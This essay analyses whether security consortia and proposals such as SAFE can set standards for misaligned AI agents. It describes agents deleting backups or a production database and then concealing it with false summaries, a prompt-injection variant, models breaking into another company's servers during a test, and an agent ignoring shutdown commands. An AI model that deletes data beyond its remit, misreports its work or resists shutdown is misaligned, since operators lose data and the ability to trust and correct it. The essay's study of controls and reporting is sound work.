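# Whether Open-Source Security Consortia Can Set Standards That Cover Agent Misalignment

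## What the consortia are and what agent misalignment means

A security consortium is a membership or volunteer body, led by security practitioners, that publishes shared guidance, specifications or tools. Companies and governments have used the work of these bodies for more than two decades, mostly as advice on keeping intruders out of software and networks. In 2025 and 2026 several of them turned to AI agents, which are AI systems that plan and take actions through software tools with some independence from the people using them. An intruder can trick an agent into doing damage, but an agent can also do damage or mislead people when nobody has tricked it. Concern about the second problem comes from a different field, AI alignment research, and people disagree about whether security guidance covers it or ever could.

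### Who writes the guidance

OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, began in December 2001 as a volunteer effort to improve software security. It became a US nonprofit in 2004 and has had an elected board since 2011. Volunteers run its roughly 275 projects and give away what they produce. OWASP's *Profit and Loss* (2026) reports income of about $4.59 million for 2025. Most of it came from conferences, which brought in $3.41 million, including $2.0 million from sponsors. Corporate supporters gave about $350,000, and individual members paid about $236,000.

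OWASP's *Project Policy* requires the foundation to approve a new project before it starts. A project can then rise through three maturity levels (incubator, lab, production). *Flagship status for two AI projects* (Clinton and Kimminich, 2025), an exchange on an OWASP mailing list, discusses a separate "flagship" title that only the board awards. Volunteers do the writing. *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026) describes how this worked for OWASP's list of the top ten risks in agent applications, which Sotiropoulos co-leads. A core team of nine ran the work with hundreds of contributors. A review board of eleven added oversight, with members from Microsoft, Amazon's cloud division, Cisco, Oracle, the Alan Turing Institute and the US standards agency NIST. The team also consulted outside organisations, including JPMorgan, Airbus and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre.

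The Center for Internet Security (CIS) is a US nonprofit. In *MOSAIC Coalition Launches to Operationalize AI Security Standards and Reduce Industry Fragmentation* (2026), CIS calls itself "community-driven" and credits a global community of IT professionals with keeping its two main publications up to date. These are the CIS Controls, a prioritised set of security practices, and the CIS Benchmarks, which give secure settings for particular products. On its more commercial side, CIS offers products and services such as pre-hardened system images for the cloud. It also runs a threat-sharing centre for US state and local governments, which now charges for membership.

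The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) belongs to the Linux Foundation, the nonprofit that hosts Linux and many other open-source projects. OpenSSF's *Participation Agreement* describes it as a "directed fund": it has its own charter and governing board, but the board needs the Linux Foundation's consent to amend the charter. Working groups and projects do the technical work, and a technical advisory council oversees them. Member companies pay to join, and larger sums come from grants. In March 2026 the Linux Foundation (2026) announced $12.5 million for open-source security from Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, GitHub, Google, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI. OpenSSF is one of the two managers of that money.

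Several of the same companies founded the Coalition for Secure AI, or CoSAI, in July 2024. Cisco lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM and Nvidia among the founding members. *Introducing the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) and founding member organizations* (Adkins and Venables, 2024), written by two Google security executives, ties the coalition to Google's own Secure AI Framework. CoSAI is legally a project of OASIS Open, an established standards body. Sponsors fund it, and any developer can join the technical work for free. A governing board and a technical steering committee oversee four workstreams, one of which develops secure designs for agents. Employees of Google and Cisco chair the board, and employees of IBM and Anthropic chair the steering committee.

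The Cloud Security Alliance, a nonprofit founded in the late 2000s, started with guidance for cloud computing. Companies pay to be members, and volunteer working groups draft most of its guidance.

The newest of these bodies is the Open Secure AI Alliance, which the chipmaker NVIDIA launched on 27 July 2026. NVIDIA's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance* lists more than 120 inaugural partners, from Microsoft and Amazon to small security start-ups, and several of them have contributed code or tools. The Alliance moved under the Linux Foundation's governance in September, according to Virtualization & Cloud Review's *NVIDIA-Founded Open Secure AI Alliance Moves to Linux Foundation* (2026). Members post proposals as requests for comments, and anyone may respond. The current proposal, SAFE (Shared AI Findings Exchange), would collect confidential reports of AI incidents and near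 misses and use recurring failures to develop security measures.

So many organisations publish guidance that it overlaps and sometimes conflicts. In April 2026, OWASP, CIS, CoSAI, the Cloud Security Alliance, NIST and two other organisations formed a coordinating group called MOSAIC, and OpenSSF joined later that year. SANS Institute's *Global AI Security Standard Organizations Gather Under MOSAIC to Reduce Fragmentation* (2026) lists agreeing on definitions of "safety, security, and risk" as one of the group's first tasks. The organisations were already publishing on agents without shared definitions of these terms.

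### Four kinds of document called a standard

A standard, in the loose sense, is a published document that others agree or have to follow. The consortia use the word broadly. OpenSSF (2026) was stating an ambition when it announced that it was "positioning" its Secure Agentic Framework as "a vital industry standard" for agents. At least four kinds of document are called standards, and they differ considerably in what anyone can hold a company to.

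The OWASP Top 10 lists the ten most serious kinds of weakness in web applications so that developers know what to worry about. The latest edition, *The Ten Most Critical Web Application Security Risks* (2025), draws on test data that security firms and anonymous donors contributed on more than 2.8 million applications. OWASP chose eight categories from the data and two from a survey of practitioners, reasoning that some important risks may never be reliably testable and so would never show up in test results. This method suits a warning, but it is a poor basis for a test that companies pass or fail. OWASP calls the Top 10 "primarily an awareness document" and discourages anyone from claiming full coverage of it, though it notes that companies have treated the list as a de facto standard since 2003. For companies that want something verifiable, a different OWASP document, the Application Security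 Verification Standard, is the better choice. A company can't strictly fail the Top 10, so a customer who insists on it can at most require the company to show that it has considered each risk.

A set of controls, such as the CIS Controls, lists things an organisation should do, like keeping an inventory of its software or an isolated copy of its recovery data. An auditor can get a fairly clear answer on whether the organisation does each of these, though how well it does them is a matter of judgement. CIS's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Agents Companion Guide* (2026) applies the existing controls to agents. Adoption is voluntary unless a contract, an insurer or a law requires it.

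OpenSSF's SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a testable specification with a narrow scope. Its build levels give increasing assurance that software came from the source code and build process its producer names. At the first level, the producer must supply a record of how it built the software. At the second, a hosted build service must generate and sign that record. The third adds protections that prevent one build from tampering with another or accessing the signing key. Producers don't have to claim a level, but if they do, others can check whether the claim is true.

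Formal standards come from bodies such as ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, whose members are national standards institutes. Expert committees draft the text and the national members vote on it. A draft passes if two thirds of the participating members approve and no more than a quarter of all votes go against it. Courts, regulators and large buyers give weight to the result, and for some ISO standards independent auditors issue certificates. But a formal standard is not necessarily precise. ISO/IEC 42001, the 2023 standard on managing AI, requires a certified organisation to run a process for finding and treating AI risks. An organisation can hold the certificate while one of its agents behaves badly, so long as the process is in order. Although no national body has voted on SLSA, it has stricter criteria for whether a particular thing passes or fails.

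### Agents, misalignment and the missing backups

An agent is built around a language model, which by itself only produces text. Software called a harness turns that text into actions, such as opening files, running commands and sending messages, and feeds the results back to the model for the next step. The agent's credentials determine which of those actions succeed. The Open Secure AI Alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open* argues that security depends on the whole system of model, harness and guardrails.

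Misalignment means that an agent pursues aims, or uses means, that its developer or operator did not intend, with no attacker causing it. Intent is the hardest part of this definition to apply, because people leave nearly everything they want unsaid. An agent can follow every word of an instruction and still do something its author would have forbidden. Deceptive behaviour means that an agent creates or keeps up a false belief, in people or in other systems, in a way that serves what it is doing. This definition describes conduct and does not depend on whether a model has beliefs or intentions in the human sense. It excludes honest mistakes, such as miscounting files and reporting the wrong number, because the false report does not serve what the agent is doing.

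A hypothetical case helps to distinguish these. A company gives an agent access to its cloud account and tells it to cut storage costs. By morning the bill is lower and the backups are gone. The company finds out three weeks later, when a disk fails and it has no backup to restore. The cloud provider's log shows the agent's own valid credentials and a series of ordinary delete commands. The log would be the same in each of the following versions.

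In the planted version, an attacker had added a sentence to a document, calling the backup folder obsolete and telling the reader to remove it. The agent read the document while surveying the files and removed the folder. Security practitioners call this prompt injection. It is not misalignment, because an attacker planted the instruction.

In the version where the agent misreads its task, there is no attacker. The agent ranked folders by size and by how recently anyone had opened them. Backups ranked highest because they are large and rarely opened, so the agent deleted them. This is misalignment without deception, because the agent reported in its summary that it had removed a large quantity of unused backup files. Anyone who read the summary that morning would have known what had happened and might still have been able to recover the data.

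The concealed version also has no attacker, and it combines misalignment with deceptive behaviour. The agent had come across the company's backup policy and wrote in its working notes that the operator would object to the deletion. It went ahead because nothing else would lower the bill enough, then reported that it had "compressed old archives". Saying that the agent knew the deletion was unwanted means only that this information was in its record and affected what it did next.

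An agent can deceive its operator without being misaligned. For example, it might follow an attacker's planted instruction to delete the backups and keep quiet about it.

Real events are harder to classify. Sotiropoulos cites an agent from the coding company Replit that made up a maintenance task for itself, deleted a production database and then gave misleading answers about it. According to Sotiropoulos, Replit's chief executive said the agent "hid it and lied about it". The deletion resembles the misread version. The misleading answers fit the concealed version if they served some goal of the agent's, but they may simply have been more errors, and the deletion alone doesn't show which.

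### Three terms from security

A threat model is a description of what needs protecting, from whom or what, and by which routes harm could come. The company above might have written that its backups need protecting from outsiders, who may reach them through documents and messages that the agent reads. That description covers only the planted version. It would cover all three versions if the company also listed the agent itself as a possible source of harm.

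A security control is a measure that prevents, limits or detects harm, such as restricted permissions, isolation or logging. Controls often protect against more than the threats they were designed for. If the agent's account has no permission to delete backups, for example, the files survive in every version. Other controls work only in some versions. A filter that strips suspicious instructions out of incoming documents does nothing in the misread version, where the documents contain no such instructions. Requiring a manager to read the agent's daily summary would help there, but it would fail in the concealed version because the agent writes the summary. To catch that agent, someone would have to compare its summary with a log that it cannot edit.

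An insider threat is harm done by someone who already has legitimate access, such as an administrator with a grudge or a bookkeeper who alters the accounts. Firewalls do little to stop such people, so security teams limit what any one employee can do alone and keep records of what each one does. An agent with valid credentials is in much the same position as an employee, and OWASP contributors have borrowed the term. Sotiropoulos calls rogue agents "autonomous insider threats", which covers both agents that an attacker has compromised and agents that went wrong on their own.

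### What would count as covering misalignment

If a consortium document leaves out misalignment, its threat model covers only attackers. A company could follow the document exactly and still be unprepared for an agent that misreads its instructions or conceals its aims.

A risk list can also include misalignment, for example with an entry warning that agents may pursue unintended goals or hide what they have done. The list can only make readers aware of the problem, though some will act on it.

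A standard can instead require something testable, which takes a stated requirement and a conformance test, a check with a pass or fail result. For the concealed version, a tester might run the agent through a fixed set of tasks, compare its reports with a log outside its reach, and fail it if the two disagree too often. The rule "No agent may delete backups without human approval" is also testable, and it would have saved the files in all three versions. But it only limits the damage a misaligned agent can do to the backups. It doesn't test the agent's honesty, so an agent that obeyed it and lied about everything else would pass.

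The question for each consortium text is whether it omits misalignment, only mentions it, or sets a requirement for it that an agent could fail.

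## The case that security consortia can cover misaligned agents

Some people who work in security think their guidance can cover misaligned agents before anyone knows how to prevent misalignment, because it can treat the agent as an insider threat.

### The argument from insiders

If a bank requires two employees to approve any large payment, the rule can stop a clerk who is stealing, one who has fallen for a fake invoice, or one who has typed an extra zero. The people who wrote the rule did not need to predict which of these would happen, and the second employee can refuse the payment without knowing the cause.

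An agent's permissions work in much the same way. When an agent tries to delete a file, the storage system checks which account made the request and whether that account may delete the file, but not the reason for the request. So giving the agent an account without permission to delete would have saved the missing backups in all three versions. A standard can therefore require companies to restrict the account, and an auditor can check that they have, without anyone deciding whether a given agent was hijacked, mistaken or deceptive.

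The argument is most convincing when the limits sit outside the model. The Open Secure AI Alliance divides an agent into seven layers, only one of which is the model. An enforcement layer allows, narrows or blocks each action at the system it would affect. Another layer handles containment and recovery, including cutting off the agent's access and undoing its actions. Chris Wright, chief technology officer of Red Hat, says, "AI security is a software challenge, not just a model issue." He reasons that harnesses, sandboxes (isolated environments for running software) and ordinary applications are all products of software engineering. Engineers know how to specify and test a permission check, but much less about how to test a model's aims.

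The comparison with employees is limited, though, because employers also manage insiders by vetting them, paying them properly and threatening them with dismissal or prosecution. These methods have no obvious equivalent for agents, so the comparison supports only restricting access and keeping records. An agent can also take hundreds of actions before anyone reads the log.

Restrictions also make agents less useful. A company that asks an agent to clear out old storage has to let it delete data. Tighter permissions force the agent to stop and ask a person more often, so it saves less work. The insider argument shows that a limit can work whatever the agent's motive, but not that companies will accept limits tight enough to be effective, or that the harm will always come from an action they thought to restrict.

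### What security experts put first

The idea has support beyond the companies that sell security products. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore et al., 2026), an agenda for the whole field, includes in its definition of AI security the use of security techniques to contain "potentially malicious AI agents". It recommends constraining agents with "architectural and institutional controls, not just model-level safeguards", and building on existing security practice where it applies. Its co-authors include people from RAND, the security company Palo Alto Networks and the AI safety organisation Redwood Research.

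To compile the agenda, they interviewed senior people in AI governance, cybersecurity and AI development. They then held a workshop where 14 participants from industry, government and civil society scored possible priorities for importance. Seven more experts judged how hard each would be to carry out. The team used these inputs to calculate a second score, cost-effectiveness, which weighs importance against the effort required and how much others are already doing.

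Setting AI security standards ranked seventh for cost-effectiveness and outside the top ten for importance. Several measures that a standard for agents might contain ranked higher. Sharing information about incidents came second for importance, and permission frameworks for agents came third. Modelling the threat of an AI system attacking the infrastructure it runs on came fifth for cost-effectiveness. Formal verification, which mathematically proves that a system has a certain property, came ninth for importance, and its stated purpose includes preventing "unaligned" actions such as unauthorised copying of data out of a system.

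These rankings suggest that the experts cared more about the protections than about putting them into a standard. The workshop had only 14 people, so a difference of a place or two means little. Some of the people behind the agenda also stand to gain from it, as Gekker and colleagues disclose. Three of them work for Irregular, which sells security testing and audits to AI laboratories, and another co-founded a start-up that sells tools for detecting misalignment in companies' agents. RAND had independent reviewers check whether these interests had shaped the recommendations.

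### What SAFE would require

SAFE, the Open Secure AI Alliance's proposed exchange for incident reports, would turn the insider argument into duties for companies. The Linux Foundation published the draft on 4 August 2026, a week after the Alliance launched. Contributors from Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, NVIDIA, Red Hat and other Alliance members wrote it, according to the Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026). Hugging Face had a particular interest because OpenAI models had broken into its servers during a test that July.

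Security companies already have ways to report software flaws. A flaw gets an identifier, the vendor issues a patch and customers install it. In *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* (Muncaster, 2026), Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs explained why this process doesn't suit agents. When a model finds and uses access it should not have had, Krell said, "there's no patch to issue and no vulnerability identifier to publish." Krell expects near misses to be the most useful reports, since an agent that probes a boundary and fails never makes the news.

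Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* gives the main terms. Members would have to report an incident if an AI system did any of the following:

- accessed or exploited a third party's system without authorisation
- breached confidential information
- kept probing a live target after its operator suspected that the activity was unauthorised

They would also report certain near misses. After an incident, they would have to keep the prompts, the agent's traces (a step-by-step record of its work), its tool calls, and the identities, permissions and credentials involved. TinyFish's *What the evidence list actually defines* (2026) counts nine categories of evidence, including records of when a human approved something.

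Cybersecurity Dive adds a 72-hour deadline to those that Axios lists:

| Time allowed | What the member would do |
|---|---|
| As soon as possible | Notify the organisations affected |
| 72 hours | Tell customers about a credible exposure of their data |
| Four business days | Send SAFE an initial confidential report |
| 30 days | Publish a preliminary factual report, where appropriate |
| 90 days | Give an update on the repairs |

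The 30-day report has the most room for exceptions, because security, legal and investigative constraints can all limit what a member publishes.

The draft states, "Intent does not determine whether an event is reportable," which follows directly from the insider argument. It also requires members to report an incident even when the explanation may be that a real system looked like part of a simulation.

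This is a sensible rule for a reporting scheme. Four business days is often too short to establish why a model did something, and a company that had to prove deception before reporting could argue about it for months. LawAI, a legal research group, makes a related criticism of existing US state laws: it thinks basic incident reporting should not depend on a list of contested conditions, and it gives deception as an example of something hard to establish. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) likewise defines an incident by its effects, as an event that caused real harm or could have done so.

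A count of SAFE reports would not show how often agents deceive people. Analysts might be able to use the preserved evidence to investigate that later, but a member could meet every deadline without trying to find out.

The rules leave a larger gap in cases like the missing backups. That agent deleted its own company's files using valid credentials, and it didn't enter anyone else's system, reveal anything confidential or probe a target. Going by the events Axios lists, the company would have no clear duty to report the deletion, even in the version where the agent lied about it. The company might be able to report it voluntarily, since SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026) describes a channel for "agent misbehavior" in general. But the mandatory part of SAFE covers misaligned agents mainly when they act as a human intruder would.

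SAFE also puts its duties, such as meeting deadlines, on companies, and the draft contains no test that an agent could fail. That might change, because the Linux Foundation envisages SAFE publishing reusable tests, detection rules and policies that software can apply automatically. For now, SAFE is a proposal for gathering the experience that such requirements could be based on. In early September 2026, the Open Secure AI Alliance still listed it as a request for comments.

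### The aviation model

The drafters modelled SAFE on the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs for American aviation. In CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*, Gabriel Accascina, a pilot and former UN official, describes using it. An air traffic controller once told Accascina to stay out of a block of controlled airspace, but another radio call cut across the instruction and Accascina understood it as clearance to enter. Nothing came of the mistake, but it could have killed someone on another day, so Accascina reported it.

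Pilots have good reasons to file such reports. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which can fine pilots and suspend their licences, started the programme in 1975 and soon arranged for NASA to receive the reports instead. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) describes the protections for reporters. Each form has a strip with the reporter's identity, which NASA stamps with the time and returns as a receipt, in ordinary cases without keeping a copy. NASA also removes other details that could identify anyone involved. The FAA promises not to ask for the reports or use them to punish anyone, with exceptions for crimes and accidents.

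Filing a report also gives the pilot some protection if the FAA learns of the violation in another way. The FAA may still find the pilot at fault, but it will waive the fine or suspension if four conditions hold:

- the violation was inadvertent
- it did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence
- the FAA has not found the pilot in violation during the previous five years
- the pilot filed the report within ten days of the violation, or of when they learned or should have learned of it

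NASA also bars the scheme's analysts and managers from holding ongoing jobs with the FAA or airlines. By 2021 the scheme had received more than 1.8 million reports, according to its director, Hooey (2021), and about 100,000 more were arriving each year. The FAA said in 2021 that there had been no breach of confidentiality under NASA's management.

SAFE has the confidential reports and the emphasis on learning, but it lacks the legal protection. TinyFish's *Flight recorders without immunity* quotes a line from the draft saying that "regulators and affected parties retain their legal rights." A company would have to preserve a detailed record of what its agent did, and anyone suing it could demand that record in court. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, describes the same problem with incident records generally. Companies are best placed to document what went wrong,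 but in doing so they document harms for which others can sue them.

The Alliance replies that security companies already share information about threats and will do so here too. "There's been very little pushback," Julien Soriano, a security executive at Nvidia, told Axios. "They want to share."

This reply is weakest for misalignment cases. A company that shares details of an attack is usually the victim, but it may be the defendant if its own agent broke into someone else's system without any attacker involved. Soriano was also speaking when the proposal was new, and companies that welcome a draft may act differently once their lawyers are reviewing a real incident.

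Copying the aviation rules would only partly solve this. They exclude accidents and crimes, and a successful break-in by an agent looks more like one of those than like a pilot straying into the wrong airspace. The FAA can waive its own penalties, but that doesn't prevent private lawsuits. The protection would fit near misses better, because there may be no injured party to sue. CircleID's *Voluntary reporting of cybersecurity incidents* (2017), published long before SAFE, argued that liability is largely no longer an issue when defenders have fended off an ordinary cyberattack.

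The aviation scheme depends largely on what pilots and others choose to write down, but SAFE would also collect the record that the agent's harness makes as it works. Justin Boitano, an Nvidia vice president, compared the harness to an aircraft's flight recorder when speaking to Axios. If the agent can't alter that record, it could expose the concealed deletion of the backups, but only if the harness recorded the deletion and someone had a reason to look.

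### What the position has to show

Besides making a sound argument about insiders, people who hold this view have to show that the controls work in practice, when agents have enough access to be useful and operators are busy. SAFE could help by identifying which controls keep failing. But no one can tell from a collection of failures how often the same controls worked, so someone would also need to test them or study companies that had no incident.

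Consortia also have to turn their advice into requirements that an auditor can test. This looks achievable for access limits. SecurityWeek's *Cybersecurity Alliance Drafts SAFE Guidelines for Sharing AI Incident Data* describes several tools that Alliance members released alongside the draft. Nvidia's OpenShell restricts an agent's access at the system level. Amazon's Cedar is a language for writing access rules that others can verify, and Microsoft's tools turn findings from incidents into repeatable checks. With tools like these, an auditor could check whether an agent's account can delete backups, but not whether the agent reports its work honestly.

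Finally, companies have to adopt the result. Cybersecurity Dive reported that it was unclear how much support SAFE would get, and SiliconANGLE reported in August that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had not joined the Alliance. Their absence would matter less for an agent running inside an ordinary business, because the business could keep the harness's records and report the incident itself. It matters more for the July incidents that prompted SAFE, because those began in the developers' own tests, where the developer holds most of the evidence.

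Those three developers may also prefer an organisation of their own. According to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, they hope to launch a safety standards body by early 2027, without government oversight. In October, Hashim and Irwin's (2026) *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* reported that a US federal AI task force had, at its first meeting, given the official Emil Michael the job of establishing incident reporting mechanisms. A company whose agent goes wrong could soon have several places to report it, each with different rules about what counts as an incident.

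## The case that they will leave misaligned agents out

Open-source security consortia built their methods around attackers and software flaws, and sceptics expect them to keep using those methods. The sceptics predict that consortia will mention agents that go wrong on their own but write nearly all their requirements about intruders. Requirements that restrict an agent's access would still limit the damage it can do, whatever the cause.

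Three sources each argue for part of this view. NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues that model behaviour mostly doesn't belong in vulnerability records. Keller, in *No CVE, no problem?*, points out that AI failures often lack the clear cause and reproducible steps that those records assume. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, criticises earlier surveys for treating attacks as instantaneous events, which leaves out harms that involve no attack.

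None of these sources predicts that security consortia will fail, and NVIDIA launched one itself. But their points reinforce each other. If vulnerability databases don't record misaligned behaviour, it barely shows up in incident counts, so practitioners have less reason to rank it highly or write requirements for it.

### No attacker and no patch

Security teams track software flaws through the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) programme, which gives each publicly disclosed vulnerability an identifier so that people can tell when they are discussing the same one. The programme authorises software suppliers and other organisations to assign the identifiers.

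The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2024) define a vulnerability as a weakness in a product that someone can exploit, harming confidentiality, integrity or availability. The definition goes on to mention conditions or behaviours that make it possible to break a security policy, whether the policy is stated or only implied.

The planted version of the missing backups nearly fits this definition, because an attacker exploited the agent's readiness to obey text in a document. In the misread and concealed versions, nobody exploited anything. The definition's words about behaviours might still cover them, since the agent broke the company's backup policy, but a reader could take those words as either a separate way to qualify or a restatement of what came before.

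The CVE rules recommend assigning an identifier whether or not a fix exists, and they forbid refusing one solely because the technology is AI. The lack of a patch is therefore a smaller obstacle than Jacob Krell suggested when he complained that agent incidents leave no patch to issue and no identifier to publish. Fixes matter more when counting vulnerabilities, because the rules treat two problems as separate if a supplier could fix each independently. That test works for two bugs in a file-sharing program, but it helps little with a model that both conceals its mistakes and exaggerates its successes, since one round of retraining might change both behaviors or neither.

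Another rule advises against identifiers for products that were never publicly available. An unreleased model that misbehaved in its developer's own tests would therefore stay out of the records.

In practice, a lot depends on developers, because they get the first chance to assign CVE identifiers for their own products. OpenAI (2025) excludes problems of model "behavior or content", such as jailbreaks and hallucinations, and asks people to report them through separate safety channels. It would presumably treat a misaligned agent the same way. If the problem is already public, OpenAI's refusal isn't final, because the CVE rules require a body higher up in the programme to decide whether a vulnerability exists. But that body would have to apply the same ambiguous definition.

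NVIDIA defends leaving model behaviour out by comparing a model to a website's database. If the website lets an attacker send commands to the database, the fault lies in the website, because the database is working as designed. NVIDIA argues that the usual fault in an AI system is likewise in the surrounding application, which failed to control access or detect malicious requests. It thinks an identifier for a model makes sense only if the problem is specific to that model and the identifier would help users fix it. The one likely exception it names is a model whose training data someone deliberately poisoned.

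That exception supports the sceptics' case. Two models might hide failed tasks from their users equally often, one because an attacker poisoned its training data and the other because ordinary training happened to reward hiding them. Only the poisoned model might get an identifier, although a customer would want to know about both. Misbehaviour can also differ a lot between models. If one release conceals errors far more often than the next, customers could learn from an identifier that they should upgrade, roughly as they do from a patch notice.

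The CVE programme has been working on its position since August 2024, when, according to Keller, it formed an AI working group. Minutes of the CVE Board (2025) show that the group was still drafting the position in January 2025. By October it had a draft playbook on prompt injection and on flaws in how software loads model files, and it told the Board that most problems arise in applications, not models. Keller reports an early conclusion that prompt injection generally shouldn't get an identifier if it merely slips past a detector, but can get one if it exposes personal data. Both cases involve an attacker. The CVE Program's (2026) forum on AI that July was about AI tools that find software bugs and the extra work these tools create for the people who check the bugs.

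Studies and reform proposals also tend to assume an attacker. *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs* (Maugeri, 2025) sorts CVE entries from 2021 to 2025 into three classes: unrelated to AI, AI supply chain, and adversarial AI. An agent that misbehaved on its own does not clearly fit any of them. In *Bridging Cybersecurity and AI*, Palo Alto Networks observes that information sharing has long rested on the assumption that a patch or a configuration change can resolve a flaw. Its examples of what the system now misses are poisoning and evasion, which are both attacks.

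Severity scores can also leave out misalignment. OWASP published version 0.8 of its AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) in March 2026. An assessor starts with a conventional severity rating for a technical flaw, then raises it according to ten characteristics of the agent, because a flaw can do more harm in a system that acts by itself. The characteristics, each scored 0, 0.5 or 1, include how freely the agent acts without human approval, which tools it controls, how much its behaviour varies, how hard its decisions are to audit, and whether it can modify itself. None of the ten measures whether the agent pursues its operator's aims or reports honestly.

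The agent that deleted the backups has the same tools, memory and autonomy in the misread and concealed versions, so an assessor would give it the same ten marks in both. The assessor would also need a technical flaw to start from. The overly broad permission to delete files might count as one, but the score would then measure only the permission and not the false summary.

OWASP does mention misalignment in the same document. It lists deficiencies in an agent's "alignment" among the causes of tool misuse, which its experts consider the most severe risk, and it cites Anthropic's 2025 research on models as insider threats. In one scenario, a trading agent misreads a prompt, makes unauthorised trades and ignores commands to shut down. OWASP lists this under "Example attack scenarios", although it involves no attacker. The risk that deals directly with an agent's goals comes last of the ten,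 and OWASP describes it as caused by attackers who manipulate the agent.

The sceptics are therefore largely right about the attacker but only partly right about the patch. This matters less for a consortium that writes its own rules, because a requirement to keep backups beyond an agent's reach needs neither a CVE identifier nor a severity score. The gap does more harm when companies use CVE records and severity scores to decide what to fix, or when a consortium uses them to decide which risks deserve a rule.

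### Ranking what people have seen

OWASP's Top 10 for LLM Applications, a list of risks in software built on large language models, shows how practitioners' experience shapes which risks get priority. OWASP has a separate list for agents, so this one isn't the main place to look for misaligned agents, but its 2026 edition was the first to check the experts' votes against a large set of incidents.

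The project collected 7,714 incident records from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms. Steve Wilson, the project's co-chair, told ReversingLabs that automated classifiers found 6,639 with enough detail to sort. The community vote counted for three quarters of the ranking and the incidents for one quarter, a split that Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) also reports. The project leaders kept the incident share small so that one noisy year of data could not override the judgement of hundreds of practitioners.

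OWASP's web pages confirm the approach but not the figures. In the announcement from the OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026), Wilson describes testing expertise against "thousands of real-world incidents". The download page for the project's *OWASP GenAI LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) also mentions thousands of incidents, but neither page gives the weights.

A simplified calculation shows what this weighting means for a rare threat. Suppose a threat can earn up to 75 points from the vote and up to 25 from incidents, and the most common threat gets all 25. If the most common threat has 1,000 recorded incidents, a threat with five gets:

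25 × 5 ÷ 1,000 = 0.125 points

If voters gave the common threat 45 points, its total would be 70, and the rare threat would need almost 70 of the 75 points available from votes to catch up. OWASP may score incidents differently, perhaps by ranking the threats instead of using raw counts, but a threat with five incidents out of 6,639 would score near the bottom under most reasonable formulas.

A threat can have five recorded incidents because it is rare or because people seldom notice it. Successful deception is especially likely to go unnoticed. In the version of the missing backups example where the agent conceals what happened, the company may never learn that the agent's summary was false. It could record the cause as a hardware failure or as the agent having too much access.

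Even a lie that someone discovers may be filed under another category. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* summarises the list's definition of misinformation as incorrect or misleading output that seems credible enough to influence a person, an automated workflow or an agent. That definition could cover both an honest miscount and a deliberate cover-up. The vulnerability databases also carry over the CVE programme's preference for exploitable flaws.

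Voters can correct for missing incidents, as they did in 2026. Prompt injection would have fallen out of the top ten on incident data alone, but practitioners voted it first and it stayed first. OWASP says that "teams fight injection hard", so fewer successful attacks reach public databases. This is plausible, but a low count could also mean that practitioners overrate the threat.

The correction may work less well for deception. Practitioners know prompt injection because they attack and defend these systems every day. But people don't know when an agent has deceived them, so voters would have to rely on laboratory research and on deceptions that failed.

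Their treatment of misinformation, which needs no attacker, is also discouraging. Voters ranked it near the bottom, although it was near the top in the incident record. Invicti calls this the widest gap on the list. The incident data helped raise misinformation to seventh, from ninth in the previous edition, but there may be too few incidents of deception to make a similar correction. One category in one year is weak evidence of a general blind spot, however. Invicti attributes the gap to many teams still judging the risk by how people used language models before a wrong answer could set off an action in another system.

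One result in the same ranking favours the consortia. Excessive agency, which means giving a system more functions, permissions or autonomy than it needs, rose from sixth place to third, and the votes and incidents closely agreed. Limiting those permissions would also restrain a misaligned agent. Wilson says that security must assume AI "will sometimes fail or be fooled", and "fail" could include failures that involve no attacker. OWASP can therefore push companies towards useful limits without ranking misalignment, although such a list gives readers no reason to check whether an agent's reports are true.

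### A remedy that deployers don't control

Even a consortium that ranked misalignment first would have to tell its readers what to do about it. Many of those readers build applications or run agents on a model that another company trained. They can narrow the model's permissions, keep better logs or switch to a different model, but they usually can't correct a problem in what the model learned during training the way a website's owner can correct a flaw in the site's code.

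Chu's survey suggests that published security research does not yet offer them much for the slower and less visible threats. Chu reviewed 116 papers from January 2021 to April 2026 and placed them on a grid. One side divides an agent's systems into seven layers, from the underlying model up to governance. The other divides threats by how they unfold in time:

- within a single call to the model
- within one session
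- across several sessions
- through something already in the model's weights or training data, or with no identifiable payload at all

Emergent misalignment, where harmful behaviour develops without any explicit attack, fits best in the last group. Chu found no defences in seven of the grid's 28 cells. None of the benchmarks in the survey tested for threats in the last two groups, so researchers had no shared way to measure progress against them, which is a serious problem for anyone who wants to write a pass-or-fail requirement.

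Chu sorted the survey's papers alone and does not claim that any cell count is reliable to better than one paper either way. The review also left out most industry reports and practitioners' conference talks, as well as research on language-model safety that did not involve agents, which probably includes some work on detecting misalignment. An empty cell therefore means that Chu found no defence in the security research reviewed, though one may exist elsewhere. Such a gap is still consistent with the sceptics' view that the two fields read too little of each other's work.

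Chu also argues, with a formal proof, that a control at one layer cannot detect an attack confined to another. If this is right, a monitor that checks only tool calls could miss a problem confined to the model. But the insider argument relies on blocking harmful actions, which doesn't require detecting their cause.

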